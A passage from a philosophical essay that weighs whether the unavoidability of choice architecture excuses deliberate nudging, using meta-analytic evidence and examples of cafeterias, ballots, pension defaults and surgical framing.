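For nudges overall, the corrected data in the reply by Maier and colleagues favoured neither an effect nor its absence. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the average was 0.11, with weak evidence that it was real. There was strong evidence (about 34 to 1) against an average effect for nudges that provide information. The evidence was inconclusive for changes to the structure of a choice, which include defaults. In *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, Szaszi, Higney and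 colleagues (2022) tried three other corrections and got averages between −0.01 and 0.08, but they name defaults as an exception to their pessimism.

An average near zero is compatible with P2, however, because P2 doesn't depend on the direction of the effects. If half of all rearranged menus sell more salad and half sell less, the average effect can be zero even though every menu steers choices. P2 depends instead on the spread of the effects, which seems to be wide. Szaszi and colleagues note that, under a severe correction for bias, 95% of the effects would fall within 1.00 of an average of 0.08. They add that much of this variation may come from uneven publication bias.

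Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (2026) points out that 91% of the observed effects in the Mertens data are positive. The corrections get an average near zero by assuming that true effects are distributed symmetrically, which implies a large number of unpublished negative results. Those results may exist, or most nudges may do almost nothing while a minority do a lot. The data alone cannot settle which. The blog also calculates that the average *positive* effect is still 0.26 or 0.44 after correction, depending on the model, but this is only mildly reassuring because the upper half of any wide distribution centred on zero has a positive average. Its separate analysis of the positive results is more persuasive, estimating that about 72% of the statistically significant ones would be significant again in an exact repetition.

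Larger syntheses haven't settled the argument. *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions* (Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues, 2025) drew on 269 meta-analyses, covering financial incentives and training as well as nudges. The average effect fell from 0.173 to 0.063 after correction, with a lot of unexplained variation. *Signal vs. Noise* (Stehlík, 2025) summarises a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses of nudging in which the corrected average effect was indistinguishable from zero. That synthesis also found no dependable way to tell which settings make nudges work.

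*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2022) provides the cleanest evidence. It avoids the problem of unpublished studies by including every trial run by two American "nudge units", teams that test such methods for government agencies. In 126 trials covering 23 million people, the average nudge raised the share of people who did what the agency wanted by 1.4 percentage points. In comparable trials from academic journals, the average was 8.7 points. Selective publication, made worse by small samples, explains about 70% of the difference. The typical nudge in the journals had 484 people in its treatment group, compared with 10,006 in the government trials.

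A reworded letter from a government agency does steer people, but not many of them. The comparison doesn't cover defaults, because DellaVigna and Linos left them out. Only one of the two units' trials had changed a default, because institutional constraints largely ruled it out.

### Is the cafeteria example true?

Kelly calls the claim that the order of food affects what people take "in this case, unproven". That was fair, because in their short 2003 paper Thaler and Sunstein imagine a cafeteria director who discovers the effect but cite no study of cafeterias.

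*The efficacy of nudge theory strategies in influencing adult dietary behaviour* (Arno and Thomas, 2016) reviewed the research and found that nudges increased healthier choices by 15.3% on average. Food also had the highest uncorrected average effect of any field in the Mertens data, at 0.66, but Maier and colleagues' corrected average was 0.02. When they kept only the most precise estimate from each study, the corrected average was 0.27, with a plausible range of zero to 0.64.

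Results vary widely between individual studies. The top result in the ranking by Replication Index comes from a real cafeteria and has a very large effect of 3.08. But the researchers varied the size of the portions, not their position, and the number is so high partly because everyone who cleared their plate got the same score. Measured by calories over the whole meal, the effect is about 0.8. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, highlights a study that changed the placement of food on a menu and got an effect of −0.24, in the wrong direction. Its writers think that averaging such different studies is meaningless. *Meaningfully reducing consumption of meat and animal products is an unsolved problem* gives a corrected average effect of 0.01 for trials with a harder target, getting people to eat less meat and fewer animal products.

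Some of this research has also been retracted. Brian Wansink's laboratory at Cornell University produced many of the best-known findings on how presentation affects eating, and he promoted redesigning school lunchrooms along the lines of Carolyn's experiments. In 2018 the JAMA group of medical journals retracted six of his papers, including one on the size of serving bowls and one on ordering school lunches in advance. Cornell concluded that he had committed academic misconduct. His work may be part of the reason some people find the cafeteria example obvious, though these two papers weren't about shelf position.

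There is better evidence that distance affects choices. A 2019 Cochrane review by Gareth Hollands and colleagues pooled twelve comparisons and found that people ate less of a food when it was further away, though the reviewers had low certainty in the result. It is reasonable to believe that Carolyn would sell fewer desserts if she moved them across the room. It is much less clear that she would sell more carrots if she raised them to eye level, and the figure of 25 percent is invented, so it isn't evidence of an effect.

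### Steering comes in degrees

The effects vary widely in size. Ballot order had no detectable effect on major-party candidates in general elections, while automatic enrolment raised participation among new employees by 49 percentage points. In P2, the word "steers" covers effects of any size. That is adequate if the only question is whether some influence is present, but someone accused of manipulation has usually chosen one arrangement over others, some of which may have steered people much less.

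The 49-point difference between opt-in and opt-out doesn't show which rule moved people, so comparing the two requires a benchmark. One possible benchmark is what people choose when they have to answer and there is no default. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, 79% of people in that position agreed to donate, close to the 82% under opt-out. By that standard, the opt-in rule influenced choices more than the opt-out rule did, even though it looks like the rule that leaves people alone. A traditional or unplanned arrangement therefore doesn't necessarily influence people less than the alternative.

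Suppose Carolyn has only two layouts to choose from, one that changes what 2 children in 100 take and another that changes what 20 take. She has to use one of them, so she can't avoid influencing 2 children, but she can avoid influencing the other 18. She may have an excellent reason for influencing them, such as their health, but then her defence rests on that reason and not on the fact that the food has to go somewhere.

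The airline with the climate fee is in the same position. It could show the fee on a separate screen, with the words "remove this charge" in large type, or it could pre-tick a box in small print underneath the total. Both are opt-out rules, but presumably far more people would pay the fee under the second. The airline has to set some default, but that doesn't explain why it would use small print.

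P2 is a stronger defence of a designer when all the available arrangements steer people about equally. In a nonpartisan race between two candidates, one must come first on each ballot paper, and whichever one does will gain about three points. We can't reasonably blame an official because that advantage exists, only for how she decided who would get it. Pension enrolment may be similar if opt-in holds participation down about as strongly as opt-out pushes it up, which would make it an unusually favourable example for Thaler and Sunstein.

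*The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications* (2025) argues that there is credible evidence that nudging works much less well than people assumed. If the arrangement of a shelf changes almost no one's choices, critics have little to object to and the designer has little to justify. The argument that choice architecture is unavoidable therefore matters most when an arrangement strongly affects choices, which is also when a gentler alternative would make the most difference.

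An employer or an airline would have to test its own options to know which one influences choices least, because the published averages are too imprecise. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* gives average effects by type, such as 0.58 for defaults, 0.43 for making an option more accessible and 0.27 for highlighting information. But each average rests on a handful of studies, and the range for defaults alone runs from 0.17 to 1.00. Carolyn has already tested her layouts, so she knows which one changes the fewest children's choices.

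## Attempts to avoid steering: random order, required choice, double framing and reflection

Even Carolyn's gentlest layout steers a few children, so a critic may ask her to stop steering them altogether. There are several proposals for how she, the surgeon and the employer might avoid steering anyone. If one of these proposals works for a decision, P2 is false for that decision, because at least one available arrangement steers nobody.

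### Random order

Carolyn could arrange the food in random order. No one would then be choosing the order to influence what people eat, which should appeal to anyone who agrees with the political theorist Martin Wilkinson that manipulation requires a manipulator who wants to control another person's beliefs or actions in an underhand way. Ivanković and Moles quote Wilkinson as saying that the attraction of a random layout is that no one is "under anyone else's control".

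People can be influenced even when nobody controls them. Suppose a million people choose between A and B, and 47% always pick A, 47% always pick B, and 6% pick whichever comes first. If A is always first, it gets 470,000 supporters plus all 60,000 people who go by order, for a total of 530,000. If a computer randomises the order for each person, about half of the 60,000 see A first, and A gets 500,000, give or take a few hundred. In both cases, each of the 60,000 would have picked the other option if it had come first. Randomising stops the order from pushing them all towards the same option, but the order still influences each of them.

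Random order avoids pushing everyone the same way only if each person gets a separate draw. If one coin toss settles the order for everybody, whichever option wins the toss gets 530,000. A cafeteria has this problem because all the children walk past the same counter. Carolyn could randomize the layout every morning, but each day's layout would still push all of them the same way.

In an election, people worry that the order of names pushes voters in the same direction. In the example, A gains a three-point advantage, about the size of the one Ho and Imai found in California's nonpartisan races, and that can decide a close contest. Rotating the names spreads the advantage among the candidates, so none has much reason to complain, even though just as many voters go by order as before. But a patient deciding about an operation is concerned with his own choice, and it is no comfort to him that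 the wording swayed as many patients away from surgery as towards it.

Ivanković and Moles find it hard to imagine what randomising would mean for a park, a cafeteria or a doctor's choice of words. This seems too strong, at least for the doctor. Researchers who study framing often assign wordings at random. Though it would be an odd way to treat a frightened patient, a surgeon could toss a coin to decide whether to say "90% survive" or "10% die".

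Ivanković and Moles's other objection is better. If the layout is left to chance, nobody can veto a bad result. They describe a cafeteria that sells food with added iron, which is good for most customers but dangerous for people with haemochromatosis, a rare condition in which iron builds up and damages the organs. A truly random layout might put this food in the most prominent place. A manager who rules out the dangerous layouts and then draws from the rest has already considered the effects on customers, and Ivanković and Moles ask why she shouldn't also rule out the layouts that do no good. One answer is that protecting customers from serious harm is a much smaller aim than improving their diets, but the layout would still be partly designed.

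Many defenders of nudging think that randomising is a bad idea. Grill (2014), in *Expanding the Nudge*, grants that it avoids intended nudges but says that it "seems silly". Quigley (2014), in *Nudging for Health*, argues that people may have reason to prefer health choices that the state designs deliberately over those that result from random processes. Both may be right, but randomising is still an available option even if it is silly. P2 still holds under random order because the order determines what 60,000 people choose, whether or not randomising is a good idea.

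### Required choice

A default affects people who do nothing, so an employer could try to remove its influence by requiring every employee to say whether they want to enrol. Thaler and Sunstein reply that this is "simply another option among many that the employer can elect". They add that requiring a choice also affects enrolment, since more people join than under opt-in and fewer than under automatic enrolment.

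Their evidence was an early version of *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, a study by Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009) of a large American financial services company. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to hand in a form saying whether or not they wanted to join the 401(k) plan. Then the company replaced the forms with a telephone system, and only those who wanted to join had to call. It made the change for convenience and did not expect it to affect enrolment. After three months, 69% of the people hired in the first seven months of 1997, who had to decide, were in the plan, compared with 41% of those hired in the same months of 1998, who didn't have to.

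The gap fell to 17 percentage points after two years and to 5 points after three and a half. The 1998 group took about thirty months to reach the enrolment rate that the 1997 group had after three months. At those two points, the groups were also saving about the same share of their pay, after Carroll and colleagues adjusted for age, pay, sex and marital status. So requiring a choice seems mostly to have made people decide sooner what they would otherwise have decided later. By contrast, most of the automatically enrolled employees Madrian and Shea studied stayed at a contribution rate that few people picked for themselves.

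The comparison is imperfect because the move from paper to telephone may have had its own effect, which Carroll and colleagues could not separate out. The 1997 group also believed that anyone who missed the deadline would have to wait until January, which may have hurried some of them into joining. But if that belief were the whole explanation, the gap should have closed within a year.

Thaler and Sunstein are right that requiring a choice is a design and that it changes how many people join. But it does so by removing inertia, which opt-in and opt-out both rely on. Calling it one more option among many hides this difference. Their stronger point is that choosing is a burden. Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, quotes the philosopher Sarah Conly, who hates having to go through all her options for health insurance, pensions, mortgages and credit cards, and plenty of people would agree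 with her. This burden is a reason not to require a choice, but it doesn't show that requiring one steers people towards a particular answer.

The company still had a default for the roughly 5% of new employees who never returned the form despite reminders. It treated them as having declined, but did not publicise this rule. Lichtenberg points out that a website can refuse to let people continue until they answer, but some people will leave the box blank on a paper form, so the employer needs a rule for them. Still, a default that applies to 5% of employees has much less influence than one that applies to most of them.

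More seriously, required choice helps only with defaults. Carolyn's pupils already have to choose their food, and the surgeon's patient already has to say yes or no, so requiring a choice changes nothing for them. Even on the pension form, where it does remove the default, one of the two boxes still has to come first.

Carroll and colleagues do not recommend required choice for everything. They think it suits deciding how much to save, because people put that decision off and the right amount varies a lot from person to person. For choosing investment funds, which many employees understand poorly, they prefer a clear default.

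### Giving both figures

The surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive and 10% die. Whether this helps may depend on why framing works. Kreiner and Gamliel describe two explanations in *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing*. One is that positive words call up positive associations, which influence people's judgement. The other is that people attend to the outcome they are told about and neglect the other one. If the second explanation is right, stating both outcomes should remove much of the bias.

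In medical choices, showing both positive and negative figures seems to counter the effect of showing only the negative ones. *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making* reports an experiment in which people who saw only death rates were less willing to choose surgery than people who saw only survival rates or both. *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients*, a systematic review, includes an experiment with the same pattern. People who read only the negative figures viewed a more toxic but more effective treatment less favourably than people who read only the positive figures or both.

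If people given both figures react much like those given only the survival rate, rather than falling about halfway between the other two groups, then most of the distortion comes from giving the death rate alone. A surgeon who mentions only survival would then be steering her patients very little. But this pattern doesn't always hold. In one study in the same review, people who saw a chart of survival only were less likely to want chemotherapy on top of hormone treatment than people whose chart also showed deaths and their causes. Because the fuller chart added causes of death, the study isn't a pure test of framing, but it does show that survival figures alone can't always substitute for the fuller information.

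The psychologists Eyal Gamliel and Hamutal Kreiner have tested double framing more directly. In the three experiments of *Is a picture worth a thousand words?*, they varied whether people got the information in words or in a picture, and whether they got one outcome or both. Using a picture reduced the bias only marginally. In *Looking at Both Sides of the Coin* (2015), they then considered spoken messages, which matter more for a surgeon. Double framing might work less well in conversation, because a listener can't go back to the first figure after hearing the second. They report that it moderates the bias in speech as well as in writing, which is not the same as removing it.

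A surgeon who gives both figures must still say one of them first. The order may hardly matter with two short numbers, but a case that Lichtenberg retells suggests that it can matter in longer advice. The lawyer William Simon was defending Mrs Jones, a woman in her sixties accused of leaving the scene of a minor traffic accident. She had to decide whether to accept a plea deal. Simon went through the advantages of accepting and then the disadvantages, and ended by saying that it wouldn't be "total justice". She was ready to refuse. A more experienced colleague then took her through the same considerations, but he left the disadvantages of going to trial until last, said slightly more about the remote possibility of jail, and did not mention total justice. She accepted the deal.

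This is only an anecdote, and the colleague changed several things at once. But both lawyers covered the advantages and disadvantages, and both would presumably have said they had left the decision to her.

The surgeon also has to ask the patient a question at the end, and its wording may matter. Gamliel, Barokas and Kreiner report in *The Role of Attention in Framing*, a 2026 conference paper, that the positive or negative wording of a question can weaken the framing bias. She could use this to reduce the bias, but she would have to choose that wording too.

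Double framing is easiest when two figures add up to 100, but most information has no obvious counterpart. Lichtenberg describes an experiment in which researchers showed people in remote Ethiopian villages documentaries about others nearby who had escaped poverty by setting goals and working hard. Six months later, the viewers had higher aspirations, were saving slightly more and had enrolled more of their children in school. The films were factual, but films about people who had tried just as hard and failed would have been factual too. A strict rule of balance would require the researchers to show those as well, which Lichtenberg calls a peculiar requirement. The researchers would also still have to choose which failures to film.

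### Asking people to reflect

One might try to change how people respond to the presentation instead of changing the presentation itself. The legal scholar Gregory Mitchell objected in 2005 that such influences are unavoidable only as long as people remain subject to them. In a passage that Ivanković and Moles quote, he says that "simply asking people to give reasons for their choices" can reduce framing effects.

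Mitchell relied on two studies. Miller and Fagley (1991) asked some participants to give a rationale for their choices, and Sieck and Yates (1997) had people write out their thinking before choosing. In both, the people who did this were less affected by the frame.

Later results are more mixed. In 2008 Almashat and colleagues asked students to list the advantages and disadvantages of each lung cancer treatment before choosing, and the framing effect disappeared. But in 2003 LeBoeuf and Shafir had found that people who enjoy thinking hard were just as susceptible as others when they saw only one version of a problem. These people did better when they saw both versions, because they then tried to answer consistently. A patient who thinks carefully about "90% survive" may still not realise that the surgeon could have said "10% die".

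Time and motivation probably help. *The Effect of Speed–Accuracy Trade-Off on Attribute-Framing Bias*, by Kreiner and Gamliel, reports three experiments in which framing had a larger effect on people who had to answer quickly. The economist Edward Glaeser, in an article published by the Cato Institute, cites a modest body of evidence that people make fewer errors when they have more to gain from being right. In one experiment, paying people even five cents for each correct answer improved their predictions. Unlike someone who makes a prediction, though, a patient who agrees to surgery may never find out whether he would have been better off refusing.

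If the patient is unlikely to think of the other wording himself, the surgeon could tell him about it. The philosopher Scott Gelfand proposes this in reply to Shlomo Cohen, who argued that surgeons sometimes cannot avoid nudging patients either towards an operation or away from it, and so do nothing wrong by nudging them towards it. In *The Meta‐Nudge* (2016), Gelfand answers that many of these nudges can be avoided. In *Nudging, Bullshitting, and the Meta-Nudge* (2022), he accepts that a surgeon has to wear something and has to give the odds somehow. But she can tell the patient that hearing success rates makes people more likely to consent, or give him the failure rate too. Gelfand calls this a meta-nudge, since telling someone about a nudge is itself a kind of nudge. It is meant to return patients to the decision they would have made without the first nudge.

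Gelfand knows of no study that tests the idea directly. The nearest evidence he cites comes from Hans-Peter Erb and colleagues, who used subtle cues to change people's attitudes to risk. Drawing people's attention to the cues cancelled the effect and sometimes reversed it. Such overcorrection would be a problem in a hospital. A patient who learns that survival figures make people say yes might refuse an operation he needs, just to be safe, and the warning would then have steered him.

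There may also not always be an earlier decision to return to. A patient may well have had a view about surgery before he saw the surgeon's scrubs, but he had no view about these odds before he heard them, and he had to hear them in some form.

Ivanković and Moles reply to Mitchell that people can't reflect on everything. They imagine that Carolyn puts up posters about how the display affects what students eat, and has her staff prompt students to think about their reasons. Jeff, a high school senior, pays attention for several days. Then he gets busy with finals and his social life, the posters lose their novelty, and the layout influences his lunch choices again. The same would happen if he were conscientious but every shop, website and office he dealt with also asked him to stop and think. At any given time, some students won't be reflecting, so the layout will still steer some of them.

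The appeal to limited attention is convincing for lunch but much less so for surgery. Jeff buys hundreds of lunches a year and may face an operation once in a decade, so he ought to save his attention for the operation. Ivanković and Moles accept that some decisions are more important than others and that people will reflect where they see fit. If so, the appeal defends P2 mainly where the stakes are low.

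### Keeping experts out of design

Another proposal is to keep anyone who understands these effects away from the design. This would prevent choice architecture only in the narrower sense, because the design would still steer people. A caterer who puts the desserts in a particular place because the fridge socket is there sells as many of them as an expert who chooses the same place to influence customers.

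Grill agrees that designers can often avoid intended nudging, sometimes quite easily, by choosing a design for reasons other than its effect on behavior. For example, a city could design a park only for beauty and low cost. A Zen garden might encourage meditation and a big lawn might encourage football, but Grill thinks critics of nudging would have no objection if neither effect counted for or against a design.

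Grill doubts that this could be made a rule. Knowledge of behavioural psychology keeps spreading, so fewer and fewer designers will lack it. A government could commission a park on the condition that nobody consider its effects on behaviour, but it would have trouble checking. Grill imagines a designer who thinks that people in the area are lonely and puts the benches close together, slightly facing each other, so that they will talk. The arrangement also looks nice and costs no more than any other, so an inspector could not tell why she chose it.

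Ivanković and Moles add that where there are only a few possible arrangements, a layperson may learn their effects after a while. Someone who has run a school canteen for a year, for example, probably knows which shelf empties first, and a rule against hiring behavioural scientists wouldn't exclude her. Ivanković and Moles also think that dispensing with experts would often leave people exposed to their own weaknesses, or to companies that exploit them for profit. Even so, they concede that it is sometimes possible to do without a choice architect.

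The difficulty of enforcement counts against a ban, but not against asking designers to restrain themselves, because the park designer knows why she put the benches there even if the inspector doesn't.

### Where P2 fails

P2 is strongest in the cafeteria case. Required choice adds nothing because the children already have to choose, double framing doesn't apply because there is no second wording to add, and reflection is unlikely to help much because few children will think hard about lunch for long. If Carolyn randomizes the layout every morning, no dish will benefit from its position over a whole term, but each day's layout may still determine what some children eat.

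With ballots, P2 remains true of individual voters, since some of them pick the first name they see. But it is false or nearly false of the election result, because rotating the names across ballots removes most of the advantage of being listed first. Someone who cares about who wins can therefore avoid nearly all of the steering that matters to them.

The surgeon can considerably weaken the effect of her wording by giving both figures, explaining that the wording makes a difference, asking the patient for his reasons and letting him go home to think. For a single pair of percentages, this may come close to defeating P2, though the experiments don't show that it does. She can't do this for every fact she mentions, and she still has to decide which facts to mention.

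P2 is weakest for pensions. An online form that employees cannot skip has no default. The wording of the question and the order of the two buttons could still influence employees, but probably far fewer than inertia does. So the employer can use a form that probably steers hardly anyone. She may have good reasons to choose automatic enrolment instead, such as the welfare of employees who would otherwise tick "no" without understanding the plan. But she can't say that she had to steer them that strongly in one direction or the other.

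## From "some influence is unavoidable" to "deliberate influence is no wrong"

Suppose that P1 and P2 are true without exception, so that nobody can offer a choice without steering somebody. Defenders of nudging often write as if it followed that deliberate steering wrongs no one. In Ivanković and Moles's summary, nudging is permissible because choice architects have to arrange the choice somehow. Hansen and Jespersen spell out where this seems to lead. If it makes no sense to oppose nudges, the only position left is to favour them, and people whom a planner nudges for their own benefit have no serious complaint. That is a strong conclusion to draw from the fact that every choice has to be arranged somehow.

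### The crowded subway car

Robert Noggle, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation, tests this reasoning with a story. Jones is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he can't help bumping into people. A rival for the job is in the same car, and Jones deliberately bumps him out of the door just as it closes, making him late for the interview. Jones could truthfully say that some bumping was inevitable, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

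The story parallels P1 to P4. Anyone who rides in the car must stand somewhere, and wherever he stands he will bump someone. The bumping he can't avoid wrongs nobody. These three claims are true. The counterpart of P4 is that bumping someone deliberately adds no wrong to bumping that would have happened anyway, which is plainly false. So P4 doesn't follow from P1 to P3, and anyone who relies on it has to support it some other way.

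Hansen and Jespersen similarly argue that if we could justify actions without asking what anyone intended, we could justify killing on the grounds that everyone must die some day. Each of us will die of something, but it isn't certain that a particular man will die of poison this afternoon. In the same way, Carolyn has to put something at eye level, but nothing forces her to put the carrots there. P3 excuses only what she can't avoid, so it excuses her for having something at eye level but not for choosing carrots.

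The two examples need to show only that "some of this was going to happen anyway" is not an excuse by itself. A defender of nudging may still feel that they are loaded, since Jones uses force and makes his rival miss the interview, and the poisoned man loses years of life. A nudge uses no force, leaves every option open and may do the person good. Few people would mind if Jones had timed a bump so that a tired stranger ended up next to the only free seat. But if that bump is innocent, it is because it was gentle and kind, not because the car was crowded.

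Neither example refutes P3, but it probably needs the condition that the person didn't make the thing unavoidable by their own earlier choices. A company that has built a ten-screen process for cancelling a subscription must put something on the tenth screen, but it didn't have to build ten screens. Carolyn and the surgeon easily meet this condition, since children have to eat and patients need to know the odds.

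### What would have happened anyway

P4 is about steering "that would have happened anyway", which could mean the same steering or merely some steering.

Suppose it means the same steering. The position of the fridge socket would have put the carrots at eye level anyway, but Carolyn puts them there on purpose. Every child eats the same lunch they would have eaten without her. A critic may still dislike her motive, but the children seem to have little to complain about, so P4 is fairly plausible here. Hardly any real nudge is like this, though. As the philosopher Thomas Douglas points out in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too* (2022), a nudge that had no chance of changing the direction of the influence would be pointless.

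If the phrase means only that some steering would have happened, P4 does apply to real nudges. At the company Madrian and Shea studied, about 49 in every 100 new employees were in the pension plan only because enrolment was automatic. Some rule was going to influence these people whatever the employer did, but this particular influence was avoidable. A critic says the employer may have wronged them by using their inertia to get them to join. On this reading, P4 is just the denial of that claim, so relying on it comes close to assuming the conclusion.

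The argument isn't strictly circular, because somebody might support P4 on other grounds. For example, Ivanković and Moles argue that the difference between acting and leaving things alone disappears once a designer can predict the effects of both. But P1 to P3 don't provide such grounds, so they give someone who thinks deliberate steering is harmful no reason to reconsider.

### Substituting one influence for another

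Douglas finds a similar assumption in what he calls the Mere Substitution Defence. He quotes Joel Anderson's version, from a review of *Nudge*, that switching a default "simply substitutes one set of influences for another". In Douglas's reconstruction, an intervention doesn't wrong people if all its influences on their choices are of a kind that would have been present without it. Typical nudges are supposed to meet this condition. For example, if a nudge places an item at eye level, something would have been there anyway.

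This depends on what counts as a kind of influence. Every nudge differs in trivial ways from what it replaces, such as who stacked the shelf or on which day. Douglas therefore counts only differences that make the new influence morally worse than the old one. This is generous to the defenders, since it is hard to see how replacing an influence with one that is no worse could wrong anyone. But it also means that defenders who call a nudge the same kind of influence as the accident it replaces are already claiming that it is no worse, which is P4.

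A nudge might be worse than an accidental influence because it is intentional and because it usually pushes people in a different direction. Douglas imagines a customer who has a weak but autonomous preference for unhealthy food. The old layout happened to favour what he wanted, and the new one works against him. Defenders often point out that a random layout could also have pushed him towards the healthy food, but in many cases it wouldn't have. They could limit the defence to people whom somebody would otherwise have deliberately steered in the same direction, but then it would cover almost no nudges. So they have to say that differences in intention and direction don't always matter.

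Douglas then asks what else this argument would excuse. In his example, the staff of a university cafeteria use a sprinkler system to release a safe drug that gives people a mild desire for flavours typical of vegetables. The spray is visible, and many people know that some cafeterias do this, but most customers don't suspect this one and the staff don't mention it. Many philosophers would say that the staff wrong the customers who haven't consented. Yet chemistry was already influencing what those customers wanted. For instance, a hormone affects how thirsty people feel, and its level depends on their blood pressure and on how salty their food was. The staff use the spray to replace some chemical influences with others. They do so on purpose and in a new direction, but so do staff who arrange a shelf to encourage customers to choose carrots.

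One might object that a drug would have a stronger effect than a shelf arrangement, or would feel different. Douglas answers that the staff could choose a dose that made the new desire no stronger or stranger than the old ones. Nudges also differ somewhat in strength from what they replace, so defenders can't treat every small difference as decisive.

A more promising reply is that the spray interferes with people's bodies, while the shelf influences them only through what they see. Douglas responds that the right against bodily interference usually rests on a deeper right to govern oneself, which critics think nudges also infringe. But if the staff sprayed a harmless vitamin that had no effect on anyone's choices, many customers would still object to breathing it in without their consent. So at least part of what is wrong with the original spray seems to have nothing to do with steering,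 and a defender of nudging could try to show that nothing else is wrong with it. Douglas accepts that a reply like this might succeed, but he thinks nobody has yet worked it out.

Noggle cites Douglas, along with Massimo Renzo's *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), for arguments similar to the subway case. But Douglas's conclusion is more cautious than Noggle's. Douglas argues that if the defence works for typical nudges, it also works for the spray, which leaves defenders free to accept that the spray wrongs nobody. Jones's shove is a better counterexample in this respect, because hardly anyone would accept that it wrongs nobody.

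### Bribes and cancel buttons

The unavoidability argument would also justify too much in cases that don't involve drugs. Kelly uses the bribes from Carolyn's suppliers to show that influence need not be paternalistic, but they are also a good test of P4. If any layout were permissible because every layout steers some children, it would be permissible for Carolyn to sell the best shelf to the highest bidder. That would be wrong, so the argument fails if its conclusion is that deliberate design is permissible.

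The bribes are less of a problem for the narrower conclusion that Carolyn hasn't wrongfully manipulated anyone. A defender can say that she is corrupt but not manipulative, and that she mainly wrongs the school district that pays her.

A subscription company that hides its cancel button can't give this reply. The company must put the button somewhere, and the position will affect how many people cancel. It chooses small grey type at the bottom of a help page because it expects subscribers to give up looking. P1 and P2 apply to this company as much as to Carolyn. If P3 and P4 are true, the company hasn't wrongfully manipulated anyone. But hiding the button is what people object to, and it wrongs the subscribers.

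A defender will probably say that a hidden button isn't a nudge, since it makes cancelling harder. Sunstein uses a separate word, "sludge", for making an action harder than necessary to discourage people from taking it. That distinction is sensible, but P1 to P4 don't include it and apply to any arrangement that steers people. To exclude the hidden button, the defender needs a further premise about which ways of steering are acceptable, and the case for nudging then depends on that premise.

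Even then, the company could get round a rule against extra trouble by putting two one-click buttons side by side, with "Keep my benefits" in bright green and "Cancel" in a pale grey that makes it look switched off. Anyone who realised that the grey button worked could cancel as easily as stay. But the company would still be relying on subscribers to make a mistake, and it could still say that the buttons had to be some colour.

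### The surgeon has no unframed sentence

The best answer to the subway case is that Jones could have put up with the crush and left his rival alone, so his shove was an extra bump on top of the ones he couldn't avoid. A murderer, too, can refrain from killing. But the surgeon can't tell her patient the odds without framing them somehow. Whichever sentence she uses takes the place of another, and even if she gives both figures, one has to come first.

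Because of this difference, Jones's rival can reasonably say, "You should have left me alone," but the patient can't reasonably say, "You should have told me the odds without influencing me," if the surgeon had no way to do that. So a defender can accept what Noggle says about Jones and still think the surgeon did nothing wrong.

But suppose Jones can't refrain either. The car is now so full that when the doors open, the crush will force out one of the two people next to him, and which one depends on whether he leans left or right. He has to lean one way, and he chooses the way that forces out his rival. He gives no extra push this time, but his rival can still ask, "Why me?", and "somebody had to go" doesn't answer the question. Jones would have an answer if he had leaned that way to protect a passenger holding a baby.

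Election officials can't avoid some influence on voters, because someone's name must come first on each ballot paper. An official who put her cousin first on every paper couldn't excuse herself by saying that every ballot must have an order. Perhaps she would mainly wrong the other candidates, so this may not be a clear example of manipulation. But it shows that people can do wrong in choosing between influences even when they have to choose one.

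### Complaints have to be comparative

The surgeon has to frame the survival rate somehow. That doesn't rescue P4, but it does limit her patient to complaining that she should have used a different frame that was available to her. For instance, he can complain that she said only "90% survive" when she could easily have given both figures, which would probably have influenced him less. Similarly, a subscriber can complain that the cancel button should have been on the account page, and parents can complain if Carolyn passed over a layout that steers fewer children.

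Some complaints fail this test. Suppose the surgeon gives both figures, with survival first, and the patient objects to the order. He has to explain why putting death first would have been better. If the two orders influence patients about equally, and neither is clearer or kinder, he may be unable to. In that case the surgeon couldn't have done better, and P3 is a good defence of her.

Defenders have to make comparisons too. "I had to use some frame" is a good reply to a patient who wanted no frame at all, but not to one who wanted a different frame. The surgeon might tell him that the other wording would have frightened him into overweighting the risk. She might be wrong, but that is a reason for choosing one wording over the other. Thaler and Sunstein offer such a reason when they argue that automatic enrolment suits more employees than opt-in does. Whatever the weaknesses of their evidence,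 this is a better defence of automatic enrolment than the fact that every pension plan needs some rule for people who don't return the form.

Comparing frames doesn't settle every complaint, however. Imagine two surgeons who each tell a patient that 90% survive, one out of habit and the other because she expects it to get a yes from a man who would otherwise refuse. The words are the same and may have the same effect, so neither patient heard a worse frame. Hausman and Welch, whom Douglas quotes, would still see a difference, because they think calculated shaping of a choice "imposes the will of one agent on another". If they are right, the second patient can complain about how his surgeon chose the sentence, even if she had no better one to use.

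## The intention to exploit a bias as the source of the wrong

Hausman and Welch criticise the unavoidability argument but accept parts of it. In *Debate: To Nudge or Not to Nudge* (2010), they write that when shaping a choice is unavoidable, it "must be permissible", which is close to P3. They also allow that a nudged action may be no less the person's own if similar weaknesses would have affected him anyway. But they reject P4 because they think deliberate shaping imposes one person's will on another, even where an unplanned layout would have influenced people just as strongly.

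Collins (2018), in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, quotes a passage on persuasion that clarifies Hausman and Welch's objection. Someone who tries to persuade by facts and arguments may succeed because of a soft smile or an air of authority. Hausman and Welch still see a "huge difference in aim and attitude" between this person and one who sets out to exploit other people's inattention. The persuader wants the listener to judge for himself, while the other person wants to replace his judgement with her own, which Hausman and Welch compare to using force, threats or false information. Their objection is to a person's intentions, so it doesn't apply to a layout that nobody planned.

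Hansen and Jespersen make the same distinction by reserving the word "nudge" for intentional attempts to influence a choice. By their definition, we are not always being nudged, although something always influences us. The definition implies that a designer who nudges should justify doing so, but she may be able to, and Hansen and Jespersen don't think that every nudge is manipulative. Critics therefore still have to say which intention is objectionable.

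### What the surgeon intends

Two surgeons, Dr Hall and Dr Reed, each tell a patient that "90% survive". Hall is repeating her clinic's standard wording. Reed has read the research on framing and chooses the sentence because she thinks her patient would otherwise refuse. Both patients agree to surgery. If Hausman and Welch are right, Reed has done something to her patient that Hall has not done to hers.

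Reed's intention to influence her patient can't be the fault, because people who give honest advice have the same intention. If Hall believes that surgery is her patient's best chance, tells him so and explains why, she is also trying to influence him, and few patients would want a surgeon who refused to do that.

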